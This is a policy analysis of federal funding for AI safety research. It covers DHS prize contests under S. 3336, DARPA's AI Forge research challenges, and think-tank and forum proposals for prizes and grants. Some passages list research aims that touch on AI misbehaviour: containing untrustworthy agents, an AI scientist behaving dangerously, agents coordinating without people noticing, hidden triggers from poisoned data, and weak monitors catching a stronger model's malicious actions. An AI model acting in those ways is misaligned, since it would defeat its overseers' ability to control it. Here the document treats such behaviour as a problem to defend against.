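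The Hidden Signals Challenge, held in 2017 and 2018, offered $300,000 for ways to detect disease outbreaks earlier with existing data. Judges relied on their judgement alone, giving each of the 37 entries one to five points for originality, impact, feasibility, sustainability, scalability and the quality of the team. DHS's case study, *Hidden Signals Challenge*, reports that the announcement of the winners generated more than 624,000 social media impressions, but it doesn't report whether the winning system ever detected an outbreak. An interpretability contest judged this way could reward a persuasive entry without evidence that its method works.

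DHS had outside help running these contests. For Hidden Signals, it went through NASA to hire Luminary Labs, a company that designs prize competitions. Luminary Labs' *Launched* describes a similar arrangement for the opioid contest. S. 3336 would let DHS get outside help again, and it would probably need to, since neither contest involved judging how an AI model works.

The department's newest AI contest is Ready, Set…ID the Biothreat. It seeks algorithms that detect dangerous organisms, including previously unknown ones, in the mixed genetic material of environmental samples. *Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat Challenge* (2026), the official listing, gives an opening date of September 8, 2026, a deadline of October 14 and total prizes of $999,990. The prize total is just below the level at which the agency head would have to approve the contest.

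The contest moves from written proposals to prototypes and then to a blinded final test (Camden, *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection*, 2026). The algorithms must provide explanations and confidence levels for their results. DHS named eight finalists in November, and each will receive up to $10,000. Up to three of them will then receive up to $75,000 each and compete for a grand prize of up to $450,000 (Newsroom America, *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists*, 2026).

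This contest is a good model for the ones in S. 3336. Proposals take little work to write and judge, so DHS can limit expensive testing to the few teams that reach the final stage. The contest also shows that DHS can still start a competition and choose finalists within about ten weeks. But it is only in its second stage, and it uses AI to find biological threats, which is a different problem from finding flaws in AI.

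DHS is a defensible but not obvious choice. It works with airports, ports and other places where a tricked AI system could do real damage, so it could choose a realistic use for the robustness contest. NIST knows more about testing the models themselves. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for H.R. 9363, the bill on NIST's AI testing centre. In the *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (House Science Committee, 2026), Valerie Foushee of North Carolina proposed adding interpretability to the centre's testing. It might be best for NIST to build the tests and DHS to run the contests, but S. 3336 only requires DHS to consult NIST.

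Another bill would let DHS order the shutdown of AI systems that it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. If the bill became law, an AI company might hesitate to give DHS a model and invite hundreds of people to find the model's worst flaws. DHS could reassure companies by having an outside administrator hold the models and by agreeing in advance on who would see the results.

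### Support for the bill and its status

The sponsors present the bill mainly as a matter of national security. Hassan argues that AI should be harder to manipulate and easier to predict, so that the country can better defend itself against criminals and foreign adversaries such as China. Banks's statement in the same announcement is about understanding changes in the labour market and doesn't mention either prize. His statement may have been meant for a different bill.

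*Senators Hassan, Banks Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Increase AI Security*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, describes the $10 million as "some of the first significant federal funding dedicated to foundational AI security science". This is an exaggeration, because IARPA was already paying researchers to detect trojans in AI models in 2019 and the bill only authorizes money. A federal prize devoted to interpretability would be much more unusual.

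August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House on September 30, 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports it. The group's president, Brad Carson, argues that organisations are putting AI into vulnerable systems before anyone fully understands how it reaches decisions, and that the bill would bring new talent into the field (San Angelo LIVE!, *Pfluger Introduces Bill to Make AI More Transparent and Attack-Resistant*, 2026).

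The passenger screening contest gives some support to the argument about talent. But newcomers could enter that contest with a set of images and an ordinary computer, and studying a large model would take much more computing power. If the main goal is to attract new researchers, some of the $10 million might do more good as small computing grants paid before the contest starts.

The Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025 has attracted little support in Congress and no apparent organised opposition. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker lists Banks as the only co-sponsor and shows no action after the bill's introduction. PolicySoup's page on the bill still listed it in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee around the start of September 2026.

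There is no public sign that either chamber's version has advanced since then. Both versions expire at the end of this Congress, and Pfluger introduced the House bill only three months before then, so it is probably more useful as a starting point for a bill in the next Congress.

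## From the 2025 AI Action Plan to DARPA's AI Forge

While the homeland security bill waited in committee, the executive branch began AI Forge, a research programme on the same two subjects, interpretability and robustness. It came from a White House policy paper instead of an act of Congress. The programme publishes a list of "challenges" but offers no prizes for meeting them.

### What the Action Plan asked for

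The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. It recommends policies, mostly for federal agencies rather than private companies, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. One short passage concerns interpretability, control and robustness. CSET's *Trump’s Plan for AI* summarises the plan's reasoning that unpredictable AI systems are hard to use in national security work, where a mistake can be fatal.

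In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House recommended "a technology development program led by DARPA", in collaboration with NSF and CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST. It also recommended an "AI hackathon", in which the Pentagon, the Energy Department, DHS, NSF and CAISI would invite university researchers to test AI systems for security flaws and other weaknesses. Hackathons are short, intensive technical events, sometimes with prizes. The plan gave neither project a budget or a deadline.

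Kraprayoon (2025) had proposed a similar consortium six weeks earlier in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists.

There is no public sign that the agencies have held the hackathon, though they may have held a small or closed event without announcing it. The Pentagon's crowdsourced test of chatbots for military medicine was similar, but it came before the plan. The plan named DARPA as the leader of the research programme but left five agencies to coordinate the hackathon among themselves, which may help explain why only one of the two projects visibly went ahead.

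This is a pity, because the hackathon would have been much closer to a prize competition than AI Forge is. Judges can confirm a security flaw by reproducing it, and people other than the usual government contractors are often good at finding flaws.

### The 15 research challenges

DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge on June 1, 2026, a little over ten months after the Action Plan. They had held a workshop in January with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The result was a list of 15 research challenges, five in each of three areas, which DARPA's *AI Forge* report sets out. In plain terms, they are:

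| AI interpretability | AI control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decisions | Build models that know when they are unsure and ask for help | Withstand poisoned training data |
| Trace failures that appear only after many steps | Record where every part of an AI system came from | Defend against attackers who probe a system and adapt |
| Automate explanations for large models | Contain AI agents securely | Protect groups of agents when an attacker controls some of them |
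| Explain why an agent took a series of actions | Correct agents while they are working | Protect models that keep learning during use |
| Evaluate AI systems that do science | Predict an agent's real performance from tests | Measure robustness credibly |

DARPA defines AI control broadly, as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which includes both making a model follow instructions and limiting the damage if it doesn't. In the challenge on containing agents, researchers are to assume that an agent may not be trustworthy and build an environment that limits what it can do. One example of such an agent is an AI scientist that starts to behave dangerously.

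Each challenge consists of a question and a page or less of background, with no numerical target. The question about data poisoning, for example, is how to build systems that resist hidden triggers when nobody can check all the training data. The report doesn't specify how many triggers a defence should stop or how much accuracy a model may lose as a result.

DARPA's main argument for public funding is that these problems "lack immediate commercial payoff", so AI companies neglect them. This is convincing for some of the challenges. Few commercial customers need an agent that can handle secret and unclassified files without carrying information between them. The argument is less convincing for robustness in general, because any company that lets an AI agent read its email has a strong commercial reason to stop outsiders from hijacking the agent. Public money may still help there, since companies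 have little reason to share their best defences with competitors.

Some of the challenges also rest on assumptions that researchers might want to dispute. The challenge on models that keep learning during use assumes that the military benefits outweigh the risks. A researcher who thinks the armed forces should avoid such models altogether would have trouble fitting that view into a proposal.

### Who runs AI Forge

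DARPA leads the programme and NSF co-leads it. They provide the management and base funding, according to programme manager Marge's (2026) slides in *Frontier AI for National Security*. AI companies contribute computing power and credits for their most advanced models, and defence and intelligence agencies suggest problems and possible uses.

DARPA's official announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), explains this division of labour. The companies have the largest models and the computers to run them, and universities have people who do basic research. In the announcement, Marge argues that neither could easily do this work alone.

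CAISI has a smaller part in AI Forge. It helped guide the choice of challenges and is one of 13 government sponsors listed on the programme's website, but the public descriptions of the programme don't mention a specific task for it. Testing would be the obvious task, since CAISI already evaluates commercial models under voluntary agreements with their developers and several of the challenges are about how to test AI systems.

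Since the programme began, the centre has changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change is part of the federal government's wider adoption of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The new name doesn't seem to have changed CAISI's role in AI Forge, and DARPA's page about the programme still used the old name in October.

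Riverside Research, a nonprofit research company, administers the programme. It invites applications, passes them to a governing council and negotiates contracts with the universities the council selects. Another company, GovSignals, runs the website.

The AI companies helped write AI Forge's list of challenges, and DARPA warned universities that company representatives might see their descriptions of their research. The companies' involvement makes it more likely that somebody will use the results, but a company might prefer research that improves its products to research that exposes those products' worst flaws. The section 24 rule on judges' conflicts of interest doesn't cover AI Forge, so a published rule for anyone who advises on the selection would help.

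### How a university gets the money

The process began with a request for information, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), which gave universities three weeks in June to describe their expertise. Each university could send only one response, and a senior official had to approve it. Nearly 130 replied, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* programme page. That is a lot in so little time, though a short description of existing research takes a university little effort and doesn't commit it to anything.

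DARPA also asked the universities whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of being chosen. It evidently expects paperwork to be one of the main obstacles to a fast programme.

GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes how the competition for funding works. Riverside Research publishes a call for proposals, and a university responds with a five-page abstract on one of the challenges. The governing council picks some of the applicants to present their plans at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. The winners have 12 months to do the work and then demonstrate the results to the council.

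Only US universities and military academies can apply. National laboratories can't take part, and companies can join only as a university's partners or subcontractors, with approval. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of their time on the project. Other foreign researchers can work on it, but they need government approval before the pitch stage.

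Each university can submit only one abstract per cycle, though its researchers can join other universities' teams without using up its place. The same limit applies to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a college with two AI researchers. At a large university, an unusual idea must first win an internal selection that DARPA doesn't control and may never hear about.

DARPA originally described several awards each year of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher". For the first cycle, GovSignals gives a limit of $1.5 million per project, including staff and overheads but not computing. Six awards a year at that limit would total $9 million. The homeland security bill would authorize $10 million over five years for its two contests, so AI Forge could easily become the larger source of money for these subjects, even without counting the free computing.

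### The first cycle and the changes since

GovSignals' *AI Forge* says the first cycle has closed. Abstracts seem to have been due on August 24, the date given in Granted AI's online listing, *AI Forge*. In August, the programme's website showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. There is no public sign that DARPA or NSF has named any winners since then.

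It is far too early to call this a failure. If the winning teams started work in December 2026, they would demonstrate their results in December 2027. DARPA plans a new call about every six months, so it would have to choose at least one more group of projects before it saw the first group's results.

DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months. The second cycle has nine challenges instead of 15 and a fourth area, AI assurance, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

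Much of the new area is carried over from earlier challenges. One of its two challenges, verifying scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise, was under interpretability in the first cycle. The other, maintaining the case for trusting a system as conditions change, closely resembles the earlier challenge on predicting an agent's performance. Grouping them makes sense because neither depends on understanding or controlling a model's internal workings.

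A more substantial change is the new challenge on controlling AI systems that carry out research and experiments by themselves. In the first cycle, this was only an example within the challenge on containing agents. Measuring robustness no longer has its own challenge. It may continue as part of the other work, but losing it would be a mistake, because researchers need good measurements to tell whether a defence works, and a future prize competition would need them too.

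The second cycle's timetable is unclear. GovSignals promised a schedule for October 23, but there is no clear public record of what followed.

### Why AI Forge isn't a prize competition

AI Forge pays selected universities to do research, and unlike in a prize competition, they keep the money whether or not their ideas work. Teams compete on Pitch Day, but as with an ordinary grant, they compete on their plans, and the council has to guess which plans will succeed.

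The biggest advantage of this approach is that it can fund research with no defined endpoint. Nobody knows what a complete causal explanation of a large model would look like, so nobody can write a fair rule for awarding a prize for one. A research team can spend a year finding out which kinds of explanation are possible. If its first idea proves hopeless after four months, it can try another, whereas a contest team may have to keep working towards a target that no longer makes sense.

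The university also gets money while the work is under way. GovSignals lists professors' time, postdoctoral salaries and student stipends among the permitted costs. A prize would require the university to pay these people for a year without knowing whether it would win.

Free computing and model access are probably just as valuable, because few outsiders can afford to study large models. It isn't clear from the programme's public materials whether the companies will let researchers examine their models' internals. For some interpretability projects, that access could matter more than the size of the award.

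AI Forge also makes results more available than an ordinary section 24 contest does. Universities must generally release their work under a permissive open-source licence, much as DARPA required AI Cyber Challenge finalists to do.

In return, the government takes on the risk of failure, up to $1.5 million per project in the first cycle, and loses the contributions of teams the council doesn't select. A team that experts underestimate can prove them wrong in a prize competition by building something that works, while a team rejected by AI Forge can only revise its proposal and apply again in a later cycle. Trail of Bits, the small company that won $3 million in the AI Cyber Challenge, couldn't lead an AI Forge team.

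The projects will also be hard to compare, because AI Forge teams will work on different problems and each will demonstrate its own results. The council could learn that five projects look promising without learning which one deserves more money. In the AI Cyber Challenge, every finalist worked on the same programs, so the organisers could tell which system found the most flaws. If two universities choose the same AI Forge challenge, DARPA could ask them to take the same final test.

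Supporters instead value the conversations AI Forge could create between government, companies and academics. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, which reposts Marge's letter to universities, argues that such conversations are a crucial step towards getting alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, into government and military use. A programme that puts all three groups in one forum should be better at this than a contest in which teams work separately for two years. It isn't clear yet whether the three groups will talk much after the contracts are signed.

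### Two challenges that might have been prizes

Some of the 15 challenges would suit a prize better than others. One that could have worked is tracing, without access to the model's internals, failures that appear only after many steps.

Suppose an AI agent orders supplies for a military base. On day two, a supplier's message lists an amount of fuel in pounds, and the agent records the number as kilograms. On day 19, the agent uses that number to order more than twice as much fuel as the base can store. The investigator then has to find a trivial-looking mistake among thousands of messages and actions.

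Organisers could turn this into a contest by planting one such cause in each of 50 long records and asking entrants to find it. They could check that the planted message mattered by running the agent 100 times with it and 100 times without. If the agent ordered too much fuel in 80 runs with the message and only three without it, the message would be a good answer. Entrants would lose points for blaming the wrong step.

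The contest would leave out part of what DARPA wants. Some failures come from a gradual drift in an agent's behaviour rather than a single step, and organisers would struggle to write an answer key for those. DARPA also wants tools that monitor agents continuously while they work. A prize could reward the best method for the simpler cases, and grants could pay for research on the rest.

The challenge on evaluating AI systems that do science is a much worse fit for a prize contest. DARPA wants methods that still work when an AI system knows more than human experts, but a contest needs judges who can recognise a right answer. If the judges can do that, the test doesn't cover the hardest cases.

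Organisers could get around this by waiting for laboratory results. They might collect 200 of AI systems' predictions about new materials, use each entrant's method to rate how likely each prediction was to be true, and then test all 200 in a laboratory. The prize would go to the method whose ratings best matched the results. At an assumed $5,000 per experiment, the testing would cost $1 million, which is affordable for a large prize.

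But that contest would cover only claims that a laboratory can check within a year or so. DARPA also wants to assess explanations and judgements about which research is worth doing, and it acknowledges that confirmation may come late or remain in dispute. An AI system might correctly predict that a material conducts electricity but give the wrong reason. Funding research was therefore the better choice for this challenge.

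The two approaches can also be used in sequence. A university could use an AI Forge award to build the 50 records or the laboratory test, and an agency could then offer a prize to whoever does best on it. Companies and independent researchers could compete, and the government would already know that the test worked. Neither DARPA nor NSF has announced such a plan.

### Where the administration does use contests

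The administration is willing to run contests. In April 2025, President Trump ordered a White House task force to plan a Presidential AI Challenge for students and educators. The challenge is meant to encourage people to learn about AI and use it on practical problems. A school team could enter a project on AI safety, but the contest isn't a way to fund advanced research, and organisers should judge it by how many students and teachers learn something useful.

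The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is closer to AI Forge. It directs the Energy Department to use AI, government data and the national laboratories' computers to speed up scientific research. The order allows agencies to attract private companies with coordinated funding or prize competitions, but does not require a prize.

At least some of the Genesis Mission's early money has gone to selected projects. In July 2026, the Energy Department chose 15 collaborative projects involving MIT for the mission's first phase, according to MIT News' *MIT projects selected for funding under US Department of Energy’s Genesis Mission* (2026). There is no clear public sign of a Genesis prize for AI safety or security.

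The largest contest is a quantum computing competition worth up to $215 million, which the Energy Department announced in September 2026. If all of that went to winners, it would exceed the total prize money of the federal competitions counted in fiscal 2023. Including NSF's Quantum+X, the government announced quantum computing contests worth up to $248 million in about three months.

Quantum computing suits contests because some of its results are easy to check. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to a given 600-digit number is extremely hard, but a laptop can verify an answer in a fraction of a second. No test of an AI model's safety is that conclusive. But resistance to a fixed set of attacks is still easy enough to score, so the difficulty of judging can't fully explain why quantum computing got the large contests and AI robustness got research contracts. The administration's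 priorities probably also mattered a lot.

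## What policy institutes and researchers have proposed

AI Forge closely resembles an idea that Kraprayoon proposed a year earlier in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy think tank. The memo was one of several outside proposals in 2025 and 2026 for funding safer AI and more secure software. Most of those addressed to the government treat prizes as one tool among many. Proposals that rely mainly on prizes are mostly written for philanthropists.

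### Kraprayoon's consortium

Kraprayoon wants the government to fund three kinds of research: understanding the unexpected abilities that AI models develop as they get larger, securing the hardware and data centres they run on, and preparing for a world with many AI agents. The third would cover the risk that agents coordinate without people noticing, or that one agent's mistake spreads to thousands of others.

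The main recommendation is a consortium of government, AI companies and universities, led jointly by DARPA and NSF. Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. The consortium would use "other transaction authority", a power that lets some agencies sign agreements outside the usual contracting rules.

Kraprayoon gives prizes a smaller role, recommending that agencies also use their prize authority for research in the priority areas. The proposal doesn't suggest a particular contest, purse or way of judging entries.

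The memo gives a price for only one part of the plan, a fellowship for early-career researchers that would cost about $40 million a year. Some fellows would do research, and others would award small grants quickly.

Kraprayoon argues that agencies could start on a smaller scale with the money and legal powers they already have. They could move 5% to 10% of their AI research funds to security and assurance, which would be $10 million to $20 million for an agency that spends $200 million a year on AI research. NSF could also pilot the fellowship for $5 million to $10 million. Agencies do already have the power to offer prizes under section 24. Finding the money would be harder because it would have to come from other AI projects, and Kraprayoon acknowledges that the full plan needs dedicated funding from Congress.

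AI Forge has the same two lead agencies and the same three groups of participants as Kraprayoon's plan, and gives companies a similar role. But none of its first 15 challenges was devoted to hardware security, and it has no fellowship. Under Kraprayoon's plan, companies would keep full commercial rights to the results and the government could use them for its own purposes, whereas AI Forge generally requires universities to release their work under open-source licences. This lets more people benefit but gives companies less reason to join.

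None of this shows that the memo influenced AI Forge. DARPA and NSF were obvious candidates to lead such a programme, and Kraprayoon wasn't the only person recommending partnerships with AI companies.

### Advance market commitments and focused research organizations

For research with clear technical milestones, Kraprayoon recommends two other instruments. The first is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy, or help others buy, a set amount of a product that doesn't exist yet, provided it meets a published standard. In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2007 to vaccines against pneumococcal disease. The donors topped up the price of early doses for poor countries, so manufacturers knew they would have paying customers.

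Kraprayoon's example for AI is a secure environment for training large models across a cluster of computers. Under an advance market commitment, the government could promise $20 million towards each of the first ten such systems that data centres bought. If they bought only four, it would pay $80 million. A $200 million prize could go in full to one prototype that nobody installed. An advance market commitment therefore tests demand better, particularly if buyers have to pay part of the price.

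A focused research organization (FRO) is a temporary nonprofit with a full-time team working toward one defined technical goal. Its funders pay in advance, so the funding is much more like a grant than a prize. Philanthropists have paid for most of the early FROs. FROs' results include the largest map yet of how drugs interact with their targets, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*.

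Clear milestones also make a prize possible, so they aren't enough to determine which instrument is best. A prize makes sense when many teams could plausibly succeed and the sponsor can't tell which one will. For large, tedious work that separate teams would mostly duplicate, an FRO makes more sense.

### MITRE's grand challenges without prizes

MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, recommended a set of national AI grand challenges in May 2025. It was responding to OSTP's request for ideas on the government's AI research plan. It suggested challenges in seven areas: biotechnology, semiconductors, energy, manufacturing, cybersecurity, national security and government efficiency.

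The submission's grand challenges are broad subjects for joint research, without targets for judging a winner. The cybersecurity challenge, for example, covers secure software supply chains, automated defence and encryption that could withstand quantum computers. An agency would have to narrow this a lot before it could run a contest. The submission also doesn't mention prizes or propose a budget.

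AI safety isn't one of the seven areas. MITRE treats AI assurance as a way to help the challenges succeed, and recommends a network of laboratories that would each test AI systems for a particular sector, such as health care. It also proposes "Federal Frontier Labs", where companies, universities and agencies would train models on government data.

MITRE argues that grand challenges should cover important problems where private investment is unlikely to be enough. It suggests that national laboratories and federally funded research centres could start the work. This is reasonable, since they have secure facilities and experience with government data, but MITRE runs several such centres and would probably benefit.

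The Genesis Mission, which also combines AI, government data and national laboratories, has since taken up part of the same agenda. MITRE allowed the government to reuse its text without attribution, so it is hard to tell whether the submission made any difference.

### The Great Refactor

In 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals for AI projects in science and security. Seven of the proposals are about security, including ones to protect AI companies from attacks by foreign states, find hidden behaviour in models, and use hardware to verify what AI systems are doing. The two proposals IFP added later, in September 2025 and May 2026, are about science.

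The most detailed plan for secure software is IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), by Herbie Bradley. It would use AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into the programming language Rust before 2030.

Much of this code is in C or C++, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch. These memory errors account for around 70% of security flaws in C and C++ code, and attackers exploit them to steal data or take over the machine. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns code into a working program, rejects most code that could cause them. The AI Cyber Challenge paid teams to find and repair flaws one at a time, whereas a good translation into Rust would remove thousands at once, including those nobody had found.

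The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed that a focused research organization (FRO) do the work for about $100 million over five years. The federal government would provide $50 million to $75 million of this, and technology companies would cover much of the rest. IFP considered a DARPA project and a new team inside government, but preferred an FRO because it would be independent, could accept private money and could change course as AI improved.

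Would the project be worth the money? IFP estimates savings of about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws at an average cost of $4.8 million each, and that fixing a flaw costs $3,000. On those figures, avoiding one flaw saves $27,000 on average:

0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000

To reach $2 billion, the project would have to remove about 74,000 memory flaws. If these are 70% of all flaws, the original code would have to contain roughly one flaw per 1,000 lines. That rate may be too high for old, heavily tested libraries. But the project would break even at one flaw per 19,000 lines, so it could still be a good investment even if the estimate is several times too optimistic.

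The bigger problem is checking the translations. Even if the organisation had 50 employees who did nothing else for five years, each would have to check about 1,600 lines every working day, so most of the checking would have to be automated. IFP proposes software that tests whether the old and new versions behave the same way, with experts reviewing the results. The expert review would matter, because experts who read AI-written patches after the AI Cyber Challenge rejected many that had passed every automated check. Better AI models will probably make fewer such mistakes and could do some of the reviewing.

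A prize could pay for part of the work. For example, an agency might offer $200,000 for a Rust version of a popular image library that passes secret tests and runs as fast as the original. But the winner could take the money and leave volunteers to maintain code in a language they might not know. The plan emphasizes working with maintainers, which is a good reason to prefer a focused research organization (FRO).

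By January 2026, Bradley had grants from IFP and other philanthropic funders to explore setting up a nonprofit. IEEE Spectrum's *AI Code Transforms C to Rust for Safer Software* lists securing the full $100 million as one of the project's remaining challenges. There is no public sign that the federal government has contributed.

IFP credits another proposal in the collection, an essay on X-Labs as a way of funding independent research teams, with inspiring NSF's billion-dollar programme of the same name. The programme takes up roughly 2% of NSF's research budget, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and builds on the experience of focused research organisations (FROs). NSF has put far more money into new kinds of laboratory than into prizes for AI safety.

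### Proposals for government contests

In a 2025 memo on interpretability, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recommends that Congress fund prizes through agencies including DARPA and NSF, along with grants, advance market commitments and tax credits for companies that do interpretability research. It also recommends that agencies prefer interpretable AI systems when they buy software.

The memo doesn't specify a prize amount or the criteria for winning. The process it proposes for creating a prize is also slow. The White House would name interpretability as a strategic priority, its budget office would tell agencies to follow that priority, the agencies would request money, and Congress would decide whether to provide it.

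The preference for interpretable systems would require a way to rank them by interpretability, and FAS admits that developing standard measures may be premature. Tax credits have the same problem, because a company could label ordinary debugging as interpretability research and claim the credit even if the work did not improve anyone's understanding of its models.

IFP's *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025) proposes a federal office, probably inside NIST, that would commission AI grand challenges and tests. About ten programme managers would spend three months choosing five problems with help from other agencies, and would then pay outside groups to build a test for each. The office would publish a leaderboard. Possible subjects include interpretability and AI agents that defend computer networks, but the office wouldn't have to choose either.

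The one-year pilot would cost $50 million. Each of the five tests would get $5 million for staff, computing and incentives for entrants, and the other $25 million would go to the office itself. That is a lot of overhead for ten managers, even if it includes workshops and outside experts. An agency could probably get more from the money by running a few good contests with a smaller staff.

The proposal is based on the observation that AI companies improve at what they measure. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 25% within months of the test's release. A public test of robustness might likewise lead companies to compete on security. As in a robustness contest, the office would need to keep some questions secret and replace them often.

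The office doesn't appear to exist. It isn't among the proposals that IFP listed in January 2026 as having made progress.

### The forum case for very large prizes

The most ambitious case for prizes is *Pulling on AI safety with money*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. It considers what someone in charge of the OpenAI Foundation should do, and proposes committing billions of dollars to AI safety outcomes. The author argues that for some problems, a sponsor can describe the result it wants even though nobody knows which researchers to fund.

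The main example is preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The prize would go to a cheap security measure that reduced the risk of theft by a set percentage, as estimated by independent "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

Suppose the forecasters estimate that the measure would cut the chance of a theft in the next five years from 20% to 12%, a 40% reduction. Nobody could check this estimate afterwards, because the company would either install the measure or not, and might never notice a theft. The sponsor could instead hire professional hackers to try to steal a dummy file from two copies of the same system, only one of which had the measure installed. This would be a fairer contest, although the hackers would probably be less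 capable than a foreign intelligence agency.

The author proposes spending a few million dollars on design before offering the large prizes. The first step would be small prizes for ideas. Experts would then put a value on each outcome, such as $1.2 billion for automatically tracing the computations inside a model, or $80 million for a one-hour meeting between a safety researcher and the president, though a government couldn't offer a prize for the meeting. Finally, lawyers and economists would work out the rules. The precedent is the pneumococcal vaccine commitment, for which planning cost one or two million dollars, according to an estimate the author got from the AI model Claude.

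A $1 billion prize from the US government would be almost six times the total purse of all the federal competitions counted in fiscal 2023. Section 24 requires the purse to be funded in advance, so the $1 billion might sit unused for years. The author concedes that earlier prizes and commitments were either much smaller or aimed at large existing industries. Nobody knows whether billions of dollars could create an industry for AI safety in the same way.

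Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, is more selective. Delaney thinks prizes work best when the winner is hard to predict, a solution is easy to verify and publicity would help. Some AI safety problems meet these conditions much better than others:

| Target | Fit for a prize | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying how AI chips are used | Best | A device that lets a data centre run trained models but not train new ones |
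| AI control | Moderate | A weak model that catches a stronger one's malicious actions on a fixed computing budget |
| Interpretability | Good for some problems | Finding the hidden trigger in a model, as in a private $50,000 contest |
| Alignment | Poor | A grand prize if a varied panel of researchers agrees that the problem is solved |
| Policy research | Poor | None |

The order seems about right, because inspectors can try to train a model on the modified computers and see whether the device stops them, but they have no similar test for alignment as a whole. For the chip device, Delaney suggests either a prize for a prototype or an advance market commitment for a set number of units. The commitment would probably be better, because one prototype wouldn't verify much.

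### Do companies underinvest in safety?

Nearly all these proposals share DARPA's view that AI companies neglect research with no quick commercial return. Kraprayoon, who makes the case most carefully, argues that companies have good reason to fix failures that annoy customers or lead to lawsuits, such as bad service from a chatbot. They have less reason to pay for defences against foreign governments or to prevent accidents involving agents from many companies, where it may be unclear who is liable.

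A company might spend too little on protecting even its own model weights. Suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion. A $200 million security system that lowered the chance of theft by ten percentage points would save the company $100 million on average, so the company wouldn't buy it. But the system would save the company and everyone else a combined $1.1 billion on average, so a government would have good reason to help pay for it.

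Like Heinrich's argument for the NSF bill, this is a better case for public money than for prizes in particular.

The size of the shortfall is also hard to estimate. In the introduction to its collection, IFP put AI safety research at around 2% of AI papers and roughly $100 million a year in funding. The low share suggests neglect, but we can't tell from it what the right share would be. The funding figure may be out of date. According to IFP, the OpenAI Foundation had by January 2026 committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. If even a few per cent of that went to safety research, finding good projects could become harder than finding money.

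### Would prizes bring in new people?

The second common argument is that prizes attract people whom funders would never have found. Delaney points out that applicants often know things about their own chances of success that they can't easily prove to a grant committee. In a prize competition, they can build the thing instead. The CSET study put more weight on paying only for success, but that supports the second argument too, because a sponsor that pays only for results can let strangers try without paying for their failures.

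A large prize may not be enough to attract entrants. Delaney also posted the essay on a forum as *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026), where a commenter called Austin argued that supporters of prizes underestimate the work of finding entrants, giving them quick feedback and making it cheap to take part. In Austin's view, some contests with small prizes have found more talent than others with very large ones. Austin's examples are writing contests, so the argument may not carry over to security research, where entrants need expensive equipment.

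AI could also weaken the argument about outsiders. A commenter on *Pulling on AI safety with money* suggested that an AI system might work through any problem precise enough for a prize. The author replied that AI is worst at problems where the goal is explicit but the method is unknown. That reply is less convincing now that AI systems are much better at such problems. A sponsor might not care whether a person or a machine found the answer, but companies with the best models and the most computing power would have a large advantage over newcomers.

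### Who would pay for the work?

*Pulling on AI safety with money* predicts that investors will cover promising teams' costs before the award in exchange for a share of the winnings, as they do with start-ups.

If a prize is very large, investors could fund teams in return for a share of the winnings. Suppose ten equally good teams compete for $100 million, payable in three years, and investors want a return of 25% a year. Each team can expect to win $10 million on average, so an investor would pay at most about $5.1 million today for all of a team's winnings, which is enough for a serious research project. For a $1 million prize, the minimum in the NSF bill, the same calculation gives about $51,000 per team, which wouldn't pay for one researcher for a year.

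Delaney recommends combining prizes with grants, and paying smaller prizes for partial results if teams share them. The sharing condition addresses another drawback of prizes, which is that they give rivals a reason to hide useful tools and failed experiments from each other. For the contests Congress is considering, this approach is more realistic than relying on investors.

Delaney also argues that paying later is better for a philanthropist whose investments are growing quickly. A commenter objected that this helps only if the funder expects higher returns than the entrants do. The argument doesn't apply to a federal agency, which can't invest the prize money in shares while it waits.

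### Targets that entrants can game

Both forum essays warn that a badly chosen target would pay people to do the wrong thing, such as building a chatbot that refuses everything. Having a panel pick the winner creates other problems. *Pulling on AI safety with money* describes a contest run by the prize foundation XPRIZE in which the organisers changed the rules partway through and many teams dropped out. Several of the remaining teams met the published criteria but failed the judges' subjective assessment, and XPRIZE didn't award the grand prize. A government agency that did this would have trouble attracting entrants to its next contest. Delaney adds that a panel gives teams a reason to focus on impressing the judges instead of doing good work.

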